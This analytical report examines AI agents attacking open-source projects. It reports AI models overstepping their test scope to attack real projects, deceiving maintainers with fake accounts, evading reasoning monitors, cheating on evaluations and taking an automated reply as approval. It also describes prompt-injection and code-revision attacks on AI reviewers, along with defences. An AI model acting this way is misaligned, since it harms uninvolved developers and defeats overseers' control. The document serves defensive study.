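*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker who kept revising flawed code got it approved by an AI reviewer in 20.8% of cases when the reviewer explained its objections in full, compared with 11.9% when it gave only a verdict.

They then tried five stronger forms of review on the 33 flawed changes that had won approval with full explanations. The attacker could again revise the code for up to five rounds.

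| Form of review | Caught, out of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | $12 |
| Add a program that scans code for known kinds of fault | 20 | $50 |
| Check whether the change removes the underlying cause of the flaw | 23 | $52 |
| Examine the whole change again in every round | 22 | $53 |
| Run a working attack that the researchers supplied | 29 | $73 |
| Use a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |

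At least one of the five forms of review caught each case, but none caught them all. Running all five would have cost $324, or about $10 per pull request, compared with 36 cents for the original reviewer. The stronger model cost the most and caught the fewest cases, which supports adding a different kind of check before paying for a stronger model.

A real project would probably not catch all 33 flaws. Four of the five forms of review together caught 30, and only the fifth, running a supplied attack, exposed the other three. A maintainer can't run an attack on a flaw that nobody has discovered. Gong and colleagues also tested each form separately and combined the results afterwards. An attacker facing all five at once would have to satisfy every reviewer, but would also get more comments to learn from.

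The extra checks did not make the reviewers reject good work. All six approved the genuine fix for each of the 33 flaws. Gong and colleagues recommend that reviewers withhold locations and explanations once a security problem appears. That would hinder attackers, but honest contributors would also have to guess what was wrong.

### Copilot's approval

These error rates became more important on 1 September 2026, when GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an approval from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, could count towards merging. Many projects require a certain number of approvals before anyone can merge a change.

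The feature is a public preview and is off by default. Administrators can allow it for particular repositories and limit it to certain files. If the contributor adds anything after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, so a contributor can't get approval for a harmless change and then add a harmful one. Where the feature is off, Copilot still comments on whether a change looks ready, but those comments don't count as approval.

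The main argument for the change is that people can't keep up with the number of pull requests, and a tired person's approval may be worth little. A maintainer could let Copilot approve spelling corrections and save her own attention for code that handles passwords. The change might also help a lone maintainer. Under the July 2025 version of GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, people could not give a required approval to work they had assigned to Copilot, and a lone maintainer has nobody else to ask.

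GitHub's rule was valuable because it involved a second person. In August, GitHub (2026) let Copilot automatically review pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent. If Copilot is also allowed to approve those changes, related models with similar blind spots could both write the code and approve it.

Since June, Copilot's reviewer has also taken guidance from the project's AGENTS.md file (GitHub, 2026). If the reviewer reads the contributor's version of that file, a stranger can instruct it, as hackerbot-claw tried to do at ambient-code. If it reads only the project's own copy, an attacker first has to get a malicious change to the file merged, as in Ghostcommit. In both cases, a false approval can now satisfy a merge rule, whereas before it would only have been a misleading comment.

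Whether the feature makes a project safer depends on whether Copilot's approval supplements or replaces a person's. A project that required one person's approval can raise the requirement to two and let Copilot supply the second, which adds a check without adding work for people. If the project instead keeps the requirement at one and accepts Copilot's approval, it no longer requires a person to approve changes. Administrators who limit Copilot's approvals to documentation should also exclude AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which look like documentation but contain instructions for other agents.

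## The fourth view: restrain the agent that writes the text

The fourth view is that whoever builds or runs an agent that writes text should restrain it, because that one party can protect everyone the agent might reach. AISI could have protected every project on GitHub from its Mythos 5 agent in July by cutting the test machines off from the site. Because it didn't, each project had to rely on its own defences. Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows for Claude Code Action alone, and their owners won't all be ready for an attack from somebody else's experiment.

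This is partly a matter of fairness. The maintainers of myNetwork had never agreed to take part in a test, yet they had to work out whether a stranger's code was malicious.

The operator also knows far more than the target does. In July, the project's maintainers saw two accounts that agreed with each other, while AISI's records showed that one agent was writing for both.

But an operator has to want the agent restrained. AISI did, but hackerbot-claw's operator may have ordered its attacks. If so, only GitHub or the model's developer could have restrained that agent.

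### Limits on where the agent can connect

An outbound network limit controls which outside addresses an agent's machine can reach. AISI already used detailed limits in its other evaluations, but not in this one. It is now adding them to its cyber ranges, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time.

Blocking whole websites is a crude way to do this, because GitHub has both tools an agent may need and strangers it might attack. An operator could instead copy approved tools into an internal store before the test. If Mythos 5 had only had access to such a store, it could not have searched for the project, opened an account or planted its injection. The store must be read-only for the agent. OpenAI's agents could write to theirs, and they used it as a message board.

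Operators also need to test whether the limits work. Anthropic had four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic says that in all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A short script that tried to reach an outside address before each run would probably have exposed the mistake.

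AISI later ran its hardest network simulation with the internet off. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a set-up error still gave the models more access inside the simulated network than AISI had intended. The error spoiled part of the test but didn't put anyone outside it at risk, because the internet was off.

A complete block would be useless for an agent whose job is to contribute to other people's projects. The stranger who noticed the green button wanted his agent to post a bug report. His software could hold the draft until he had read it, so that he could delete the sentence addressed to the triage bot. The software would have to show him the raw text, because an injection can be invisible on the displayed page. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) explains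 that Mythos 5 put its injection in a comment that GitHub's page doesn't display but programs can read.

### Watching the agent while it works

General security monitoring alerted AISI on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. AISI is now adding live monitoring of evaluations, which can block actions outside the test.

Such a monitor could have stopped the attack at several points before the agent posted anything. The Hacker News reports that before opening the pull request, the agent looked up both maintainers, checked that an email address worked and estimated when its target would be online. It also had to create an account. Downloading tools doesn't require an account in an invented name, so a simple rule could have paused the run there without anyone judging the agent's intent.

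Some monitors read the model's written reasoning instead. OpenAI uses them wherever Astra works as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and they can alert its security staff to interrupt dangerous activity. The reasoning may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but it can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately. But The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's bad arguments made the attack look justified.

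Both statements can be true if a different monitor would have caught the attack. Still, a monitor that accepts an agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent has concluded that a maintainer is simulated, its reasoning will describe an attack on a simulation. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors of its reasoning when researchers told it to, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A monitor should therefore also check the agent's actions. Anthropic's auto mode does this when it judges a command without seeing the agent's explanation.

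Somebody also has to act on the alerts. OpenAI's staff received one about the improvised message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue.

Operators can search old transcripts for attacks they missed. AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time of its disclosure, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. A search like this comes too late to protect the target, but it can show whether an incident was part of a pattern.

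### Clear limits and solvable tasks

The instructions for the July test listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. But the instructions didn't cover how the agents were allowed to use the internet, as OpenAI notes in its account of the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had not previously thought models with alignment training needed such instructions.

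AISI will also check that each task can be solved in the intended way. An agent that believes no permitted solution exists has to either give up or break the rules, and developers mostly train agents to keep going. The published message from the Hugging Face incident listed the task being impossible as one reason for continuing. But solvable tasks would not have prevented everything that happened in July, since some agents went outside the test even when they had all the instructions they needed.

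Agents also overstep in less dramatic ways. AISI reported in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, meaning the model took an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

A warning works much better before an attack than during one. Anthropic replayed the July incident from the transcript and edited the notes Mythos 5 had kept on its progress. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model began the attack in 83% of replays without a warning and in 13% when the notes warned explicitly that its actions could harm real people. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real.

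Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model treated its own progress notes as proof that somebody had already validated the plan.

The AISI replays by Järviniemi and colleagues seem to contradict the first of these results, because up to 16 statements about the maintainer failed to stop Mythos 5. However, those replays began just before the agent submitted its malicious code, when it had already done much of the work. Only an explicit instruction not to attack usually stopped it. An operator should therefore state both facts and prohibitions at the start. The software should also add the prohibitions to every new summary of the agent's work, rather than rely on the agent to copy them.

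### AISI's simulation of September 2026

On 28 September, AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models would repeat this kind of behaviour. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, with its cyber classifiers off and in a simulation not connected to real systems. Astra, in 29.2% of its runs, completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

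Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an attack that Astra proposed after AISI gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. The model chose a piece of software outside the evaluation, wrote malicious code for it and created false identities. It then made some harmless contributions and used other identities to support the malicious change until the simulated reviewer approved it.

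The activities AISI listed were creating false identities, posting comments from fake accounts against accurate security reviews, and delivering malicious code. The list did not include prompt injection against other AI systems, though AISI did not present it as complete. The 29.2% is therefore not a rate of prompt injection. A false comment about a security review could still mislead an automated reviewer that reads the discussion, even if the comment contains no instructions.

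AISI then rewrote the task to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so clearer limits aren't enough for this model. Help Net Security doesn't give a rate for the rewritten version, so it's unclear how much they helped.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Asking is a useful habit, but the test's reply left the decision to Astra. An operator who leaves an agent unattended could make the automatic answer "no", at least for any action that affects an outsider.

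AISI warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

### Training agents to stay within their task

OpenAI treats alignment, and therefore the training behind it, as its main means of prevention. It reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. In another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

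These results are hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Skill may explain part of that gap, because AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks and Astra is a much better hacker. In AISI's hardest network simulation, Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while Sol never succeeded. But Järviniemi and colleagues counted attempts and found a similar gap, 32% for Astra against 7% for Sol, so skill can't be the whole explanation.

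A more likely reason is that the tests put the models in different situations. A model can finish most coding tasks without attacking anyone, whereas AISI's simulation began with a record of failure. Astra may well stay within its limits more often in everyday work and still be more dangerous when a task is going badly, and a developer who measured only everyday work would miss that danger.

Other models' results suggest that training can greatly affect whether a model starts such an attack. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that three other models began the July attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks by any means, developers could try rewarding a model for reporting that it can't finish a task within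 the rules.

Such training would start from known failures, as AISI's simulation did. AISI found past incidents valuable for testing a model. But it cautioned that a full assessment requires finding failures earlier models never showed, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

### What GitHub can do

GitHub sits between the writing agent and all its possible targets, so it can act even when the operator won't. Its sign-up checks, the obvious place to start, are a weak barrier. The Hacker News reports that they blocked some of Mythos 5's attempts to register, but a later attempt met no check. In the same AISI evaluation, while registering with other internet services, GPT-5.6 Sol got past four tests meant to block automated programs, according to iTnews.

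Labels on agents' accounts would help maintainers decide how much to trust a report. The recipe app's maintainer could let her bot categorize issues from agents but not run commands in them. GitHub already marks apps as bots, but Mythos 5 and hackerbot-claw apparently used ordinary accounts. An agent posing as a person won't label itself, so the label has to come from something the agent doesn't control. For example, an operator could register one account for its agent and block the agent from posting through any other.

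The label should also identify the operator, which GitHub's bot mark doesn't do. The hackerbot-claw account was described in its profile as an AI agent, but the profile didn't identify anyone the projects it attacked could hold responsible.

Rate limits would mainly hinder large campaigns. If GitHub let each new account contact five unfamiliar projects a day, 100 accounts would need 20 days to send one injection to each of 10,000 projects, which would give GitHub time to notice the repeated text. The limit would not have affected hackerbot-claw, which posted in nine repositories over four days, or Mythos 5, which concentrated on one project.

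After the July incident, GitHub and AISI removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had interacted with. Removal matters more for an injection than for an ordinary malicious message, because a bot searching old issues for duplicates might read the injection weeks later. Removal also stops other agents from reusing accounts and instructions, as some did in AISI's test. But GitHub should keep a private copy of what it removes. Datadog's staff could count hackerbot-claw's posts only because an activity log was still available after the account was gone.

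GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. AISI's incident report does not say which terms, or who would have been liable if the malicious code had reached users. Banning an account does little to stop an agent that can open another, so the terms can deter attacks only if GitHub can hold the operator to them. The operator here was a government body that came forward. It had given the agent internet access, switched off the classifiers and written the instructions, so it had the most control over what happened, although Anthropic had trained the model.

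AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review of the incident. Its blog had listed no such review by 26 October.

### Attackers who run their own agents

The operator's measures don't help when the operator is the attacker, because a criminal won't cut an agent off from its targets or add a monitor to stop it. If the criminal uses a model on a developer's servers, the developer can still intervene. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful cyber requests, runs classifiers on their use, and looks for abuse afterwards in order to disrupt it. If hackerbot-claw really ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic might have been able to do something similar.

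A developer can't do this for an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. The attacker can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to refuse less, and the developer never sees the requests. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, restricting a closed model keeps its level of skill from such attackers for about half a year. An attacker may not need that much skill, since people were writing successful injections long before these models existed.

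Restrictions on closed models can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading American models got in the way, so it used the open-weight GLM 5.2 instead.

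## Is an AI attacker a new problem or a cheaper version of an old one?

Suppose the recipe app's maintainer has already protected her pipeline against human attackers. If AI agents only repeat those attacks with less effort, she may not need to do much more. But if they attack in new ways, or when nobody wants them to, her pipeline's security also depends on the AI labs that built them, which she has never dealt with. People disagree about defences largely because they disagree about which of these is true.

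Prompt injection is fairly new, whether a person or an AI writes it, because it only works when an AI reads it. People disagree about whether it matters that the writer is also an AI agent.

### Known faults and human criminals

People who see an old problem can point to how hackerbot-claw succeeded. Pillar Security's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026) traces five of the attacker's techniques to the same mistake, workflows that ran a stranger's code with the project's permissions. A person could have exploited it in the same way. The attacker's newer technique, injecting text into AI readers, failed all four times.

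Pillar also examined the altered Trivy add-on for code editors, which it attributes to hackerbot-claw. The add-on looked for five AI coding tools on the developer's machine, started them with their permission checks off, and told them to collect credentials. The tools treated any program that started them as the developer. One version told the tools to put what they collected in public repositories, but Pillar found no sign of those repositories. The add-on is no longer available. This attack also relied on an old kind of attack, because the attacker first had to get malicious software onto the machine.

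People have found many weaknesses in AI readers by hand. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes flaws that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in 2025. Several of them let an injection run commands or widen an agent's permissions. In June 2026, researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme showed that a clean-looking repository could lead Claude Code to give an attacker remote access to a developer's machine, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). The agent treated the repository's files as trusted guidance. Running the agent in a sandbox without credentials would have limited the damage.

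Human criminals are now building injection tools as well. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes sellers on closed forums offering programs that put injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint also cites a scam page, found by the security team Unit 42, with text meant to make AI advertising reviewers approve it. A dishonest contributor might try the same kind of attack to get code approved by an automated reviewer.

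These tools don't yet seem to have changed much. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using the techniques widely. Google scanned the public web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling.

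One group of websites told AI agents to pay a small cryptocurrency fee for a fake software licence. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler tested the trick on 26 models in a sandbox, and four of them paid. Those four believed the page's claim that the user owed a fee, and requiring the user to approve payments would have stopped them. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the amount the site requested. The site's code was heavily commented, as is typical of AI-written programs, so a person may have built it with AI help.

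### Two sceptical readings of the July incident

Willison was surprised that AISI had run its agents without restricting their network access. With that access and the cyber classifiers off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. On this view, the attacks resulted from an ordinary security mistake by AISI.

Willison is probably right that this was predictable, but a predictable problem can still be new. A human tester with the same task and internet connection would be very unlikely to attack a stranger's project, if only because it is a crime. AISI had to plan for an attacker that the law would not deter, and it admits that it was too slow to revisit its judgement about internet access as models improved.

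Schneier read the instructions that AISI gave the agents and concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. He calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. A reader's comment under his article quotes an instruction telling agents not to give up if their first approach failed. If Schneier is right, the main fault lay in the wording of the task, and people have long exploited badly worded rules.

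The later replays partly support him, because Mythos 5 usually stopped when researchers explicitly told it not to attack. But GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed an attack in simulation even after AISI had limited the task to local systems. The July instructions also listed the networks the agents could attack, and most people would take such a list to exclude all others. Loopholes explain much of what happened in July, but not why a model would read its instructions so differently from a person.

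Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new models. That seems unlikely in this case, because AISI doesn't sell models and its report exposed its own mistakes.

### When a lower price changes the attack

Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog take a position between the two. They say that agents like hackerbot-claw make experimenting easier for attackers and create more work for security teams. They advise open-source projects to assume that someone will be continuously testing their workflows.

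A large enough fall in cost can matter as much as a new technique. An attempt is worth making if it costs less than *pV*, where *p* is the chance of success and *V* is what success is worth to the attacker. If *p* is 0.24%, the chance per attempt implied by the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and a stolen credential is worth $1,000, an attempt is worth making only if it costs less than about $2.40.

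For *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) spent about $20,000 on 144 hours of attacks by seven experts, or roughly $139 an hour. At that price, an expert would have to write a new injection every minute to break even. An agent can probably write injections for much less, so attacks that no expert would bother with could become profitable.

Some attackers run AI agents at other people's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool that runs on stolen keys to AI services. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which the security company Bitsight could not verify. The tool scans for weaknesses in general, not for AI readers in particular. Bitsight found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP on 16 criminal forums rose 67% between February and August 2026, though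 forum talk is weak evidence of attacks.

A simple script could already send one fixed text to thousands of projects. Agents save an attacker much more work when each target needs its own text. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the best models increasingly have to be attacked with tailored text. In a simulated office, seven fixed templates succeeded 0.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.8% against GPT-5.5. When people and programs adapted their attacks to a set of banking tasks, at least one attack worked on 14.3% of the tasks for Opus 4.7 and 19.0% for GPT-5.5. Comparing the two sets of figures exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because the adapted attacks had many more chances on each task.

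The recorded cases give only modest support for the claim that agents attack many targets. The only supporting case is hackerbot-claw, which posted in nine repositories over four days, and a person with a script could have done the same.

### Attackers who adapt and persist

Both hackerbot-claw and Mythos 5 adapted during their attacks. According to Pillar, Claude refused hackerbot-claw's altered instruction file at ambient-code, and the attacker returned 12 minutes later with a milder version. At awesome-go, the attack that stole a token came 11 minutes after the first one that ran. iTnews reports that when another user called Mythos 5's code malicious, the agent replaced the harmful part with a new variant and said publicly that it had corrected an accident. Human attackers also revise their work, but they have to decide that another attempt is worth their time.

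Pillar's evidence weakens hackerbot-claw as an example of an agent that keeps going by itself. The account was active in four sessions at similar times of day, as if a person had gone away and come back. Someone also appears to have started a workflow by hand ten times, and the attacker began posting public updates from the account much less often soon after the theft at Trivy. Pillar concludes that the attacker was "a human operator using an LLM as an execution layer", with the person choosing targets and the model writing and submitting the attacks.

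That fits the record better than full autonomy, but it isn't proven, because an agent could have changed the update schedule itself. The evidence for autonomy is also inconclusive. Pillar points out that the attacker once added code to a new copy of a project 11 seconds after creating the copy, faster than anyone could type, but an ordinary script could do that. The claim that agents persist for many hours without a person therefore rests mainly on Mythos 5's 34.5-hour attack.

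The same attack is the only recorded case of an agent combining prompt injection with the deception of people. This is worrying for a project that relies on both an AI reviewer and a human one, because the attacker can try to use each reviewer's approval to persuade the other. But human fraudsters also use false identities, and a single run can't show how often agents would do this.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

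The strongest argument that this is a new problem is that an agent may attack when nobody wants it to. AISI describes the July behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI says it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. iTnews reports that Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", although it then treated the developers as part of the exercise.

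The evidence that AI agents use prompt injection without being told to comes from one AISI evaluation. There is more evidence for attacks in general that nobody ordered, because agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic also attacked outsiders, and models have repeated the behaviour in simulations. All of these cases came from testing. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity elsewhere, but warns that it could become more common as models grow more capable and accessible.

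An attacker without a human motive would be hard for maintainers to predict. The calculation with *pV* depends on somebody wanting what the target has. Mythos 5 chose a small project that a criminal would probably have ignored, because it mistook the project for part of the challenge. An agent that makes a similar mistake could attack the recipe app even if its maintainer reasonably thinks it isn't worth attacking. The operator of such an agent, though, would want to stop the attack, unlike a criminal.

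### Agents compared with human experts

If AI agents are just cheaper than human experts, they should find roughly the same attacks. In the nearest comparison, Nasr and colleagues attacked published defences with an automated search program and also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

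The program missed attacks that people could find, but this doesn't show that one expert would beat one agent. If each of 500 people independently had only a 1% chance of solving a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is more than 99%. The test also dates from October 2025, and automated attackers have improved since.

*AutoPI* (2026) describes a newer program that adapts its injections to the target without prior training. Against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, its successful attacks covered 31 of 34 known techniques, while none of three other adaptive programs covered more than 22. It also had the lowest cost per attempt. This breadth could matter to a maintainer whose detector recognises only a few techniques. But the experiment compared the program only with other programs, so it doesn't show whether it found anything a skilled person would miss.

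Practicing on a cheaper model may not help an attacker much. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that injections tuned on smaller open models did not work on GPT-5. An attacker may therefore need access to the same model the target uses, which they can usually buy or get with a stolen API key.

Zhang and colleagues used both human experts and automated attackers, but their main results combine the successes of both. All these tests used standard benchmark tasks. Nobody appears to have published attack success rates for agents and human experts on the same code pipelines.

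### Where to spend on defence

The two answers lead to different budgets, but the differences are larger for some defences than for others.

| Defence | If agents are cheaper human attackers | If agents are a new kind of attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Train the reading agent | Prepare it for many more attempts at known tricks | Also test it against agents that adapt for hours |
| Limit what the reading agent can do | Spend most here, starting with known script faults | Spend as much here, even on projects with little to steal |
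| Add reviewers, detectors and human approval | Automate the first check so that people can cope with the volume | Also check whether accounts that support a change are independent |
| Restrain the writing agent | Spend mainly on detecting criminal customers | Spend heavily on network limits and live monitoring during tests |

An individual maintainer would do much the same whether the problem is new or old. AISI calls the behaviour new but says standard security practice is still the most effective response. Fixing scripts and narrowing permissions works against both people and agents, and would have stopped most of hackerbot-claw's successful attacks. The distinction matters much more to AI developers and testing bodies, because only they can prevent an unintended attack before it reaches a third party.

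Some protections for the reading agent also work whoever the attacker is. Zhang and colleagues converted outside text into images before the model read it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in an image. On the banking tasks, this reduced the combined success rate of human and automated attackers against Claude Haiku 4.5 from 97.6% to 9.5%. It hardly helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose rate fell only from 100% to 97.8%. It also makes coding work less reliable, because that work requires exact copying. Haiku 4.5 solved 57% of a set of real GitHub issues with the images, compared with 66% without them.

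### Evidence that would settle the question

If an agent carried out a successful injection outside a test without anyone asking it to, that would be strong evidence of a new problem. The public record on GitHub would not be enough to show that nobody had asked, as the dispute over hackerbot-claw shows. Investigators would need the operator's instructions and the agent's record of its work, which an operator who is embarrassed or afraid of being sued may not release.

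Researchers could already run the missing comparison between human experts and agents using GitInject, which creates temporary projects with real AI workflows. Both groups would get identical copies of the projects, the same information and the same budget. The researchers would need to report the cost of each success and the results for each expert, not just for the whole group. If agents found the same weaknesses for less money, that would support the view that they are a cheaper version of an old problem, while regularly finding weaknesses the experts missed would support the view that they are a new one.

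In Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub, nine of the 43 injections named the target's own tools or output fields. Repeating the search could show whether agents are changing real attacks by making this tailoring easier. If they are, the share of tailored injections should rise, and more of the targets should be small projects that a person would not have bothered to study.

To test Schneier's explanation, researchers could instead give the same model the same difficult task with vague limits and with explicit ones, and count how often it attacks an outsider. If clear limits reduced the rate almost to zero across many models, careful wording would solve most of the problem. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that clear limits would not have this effect on every model.
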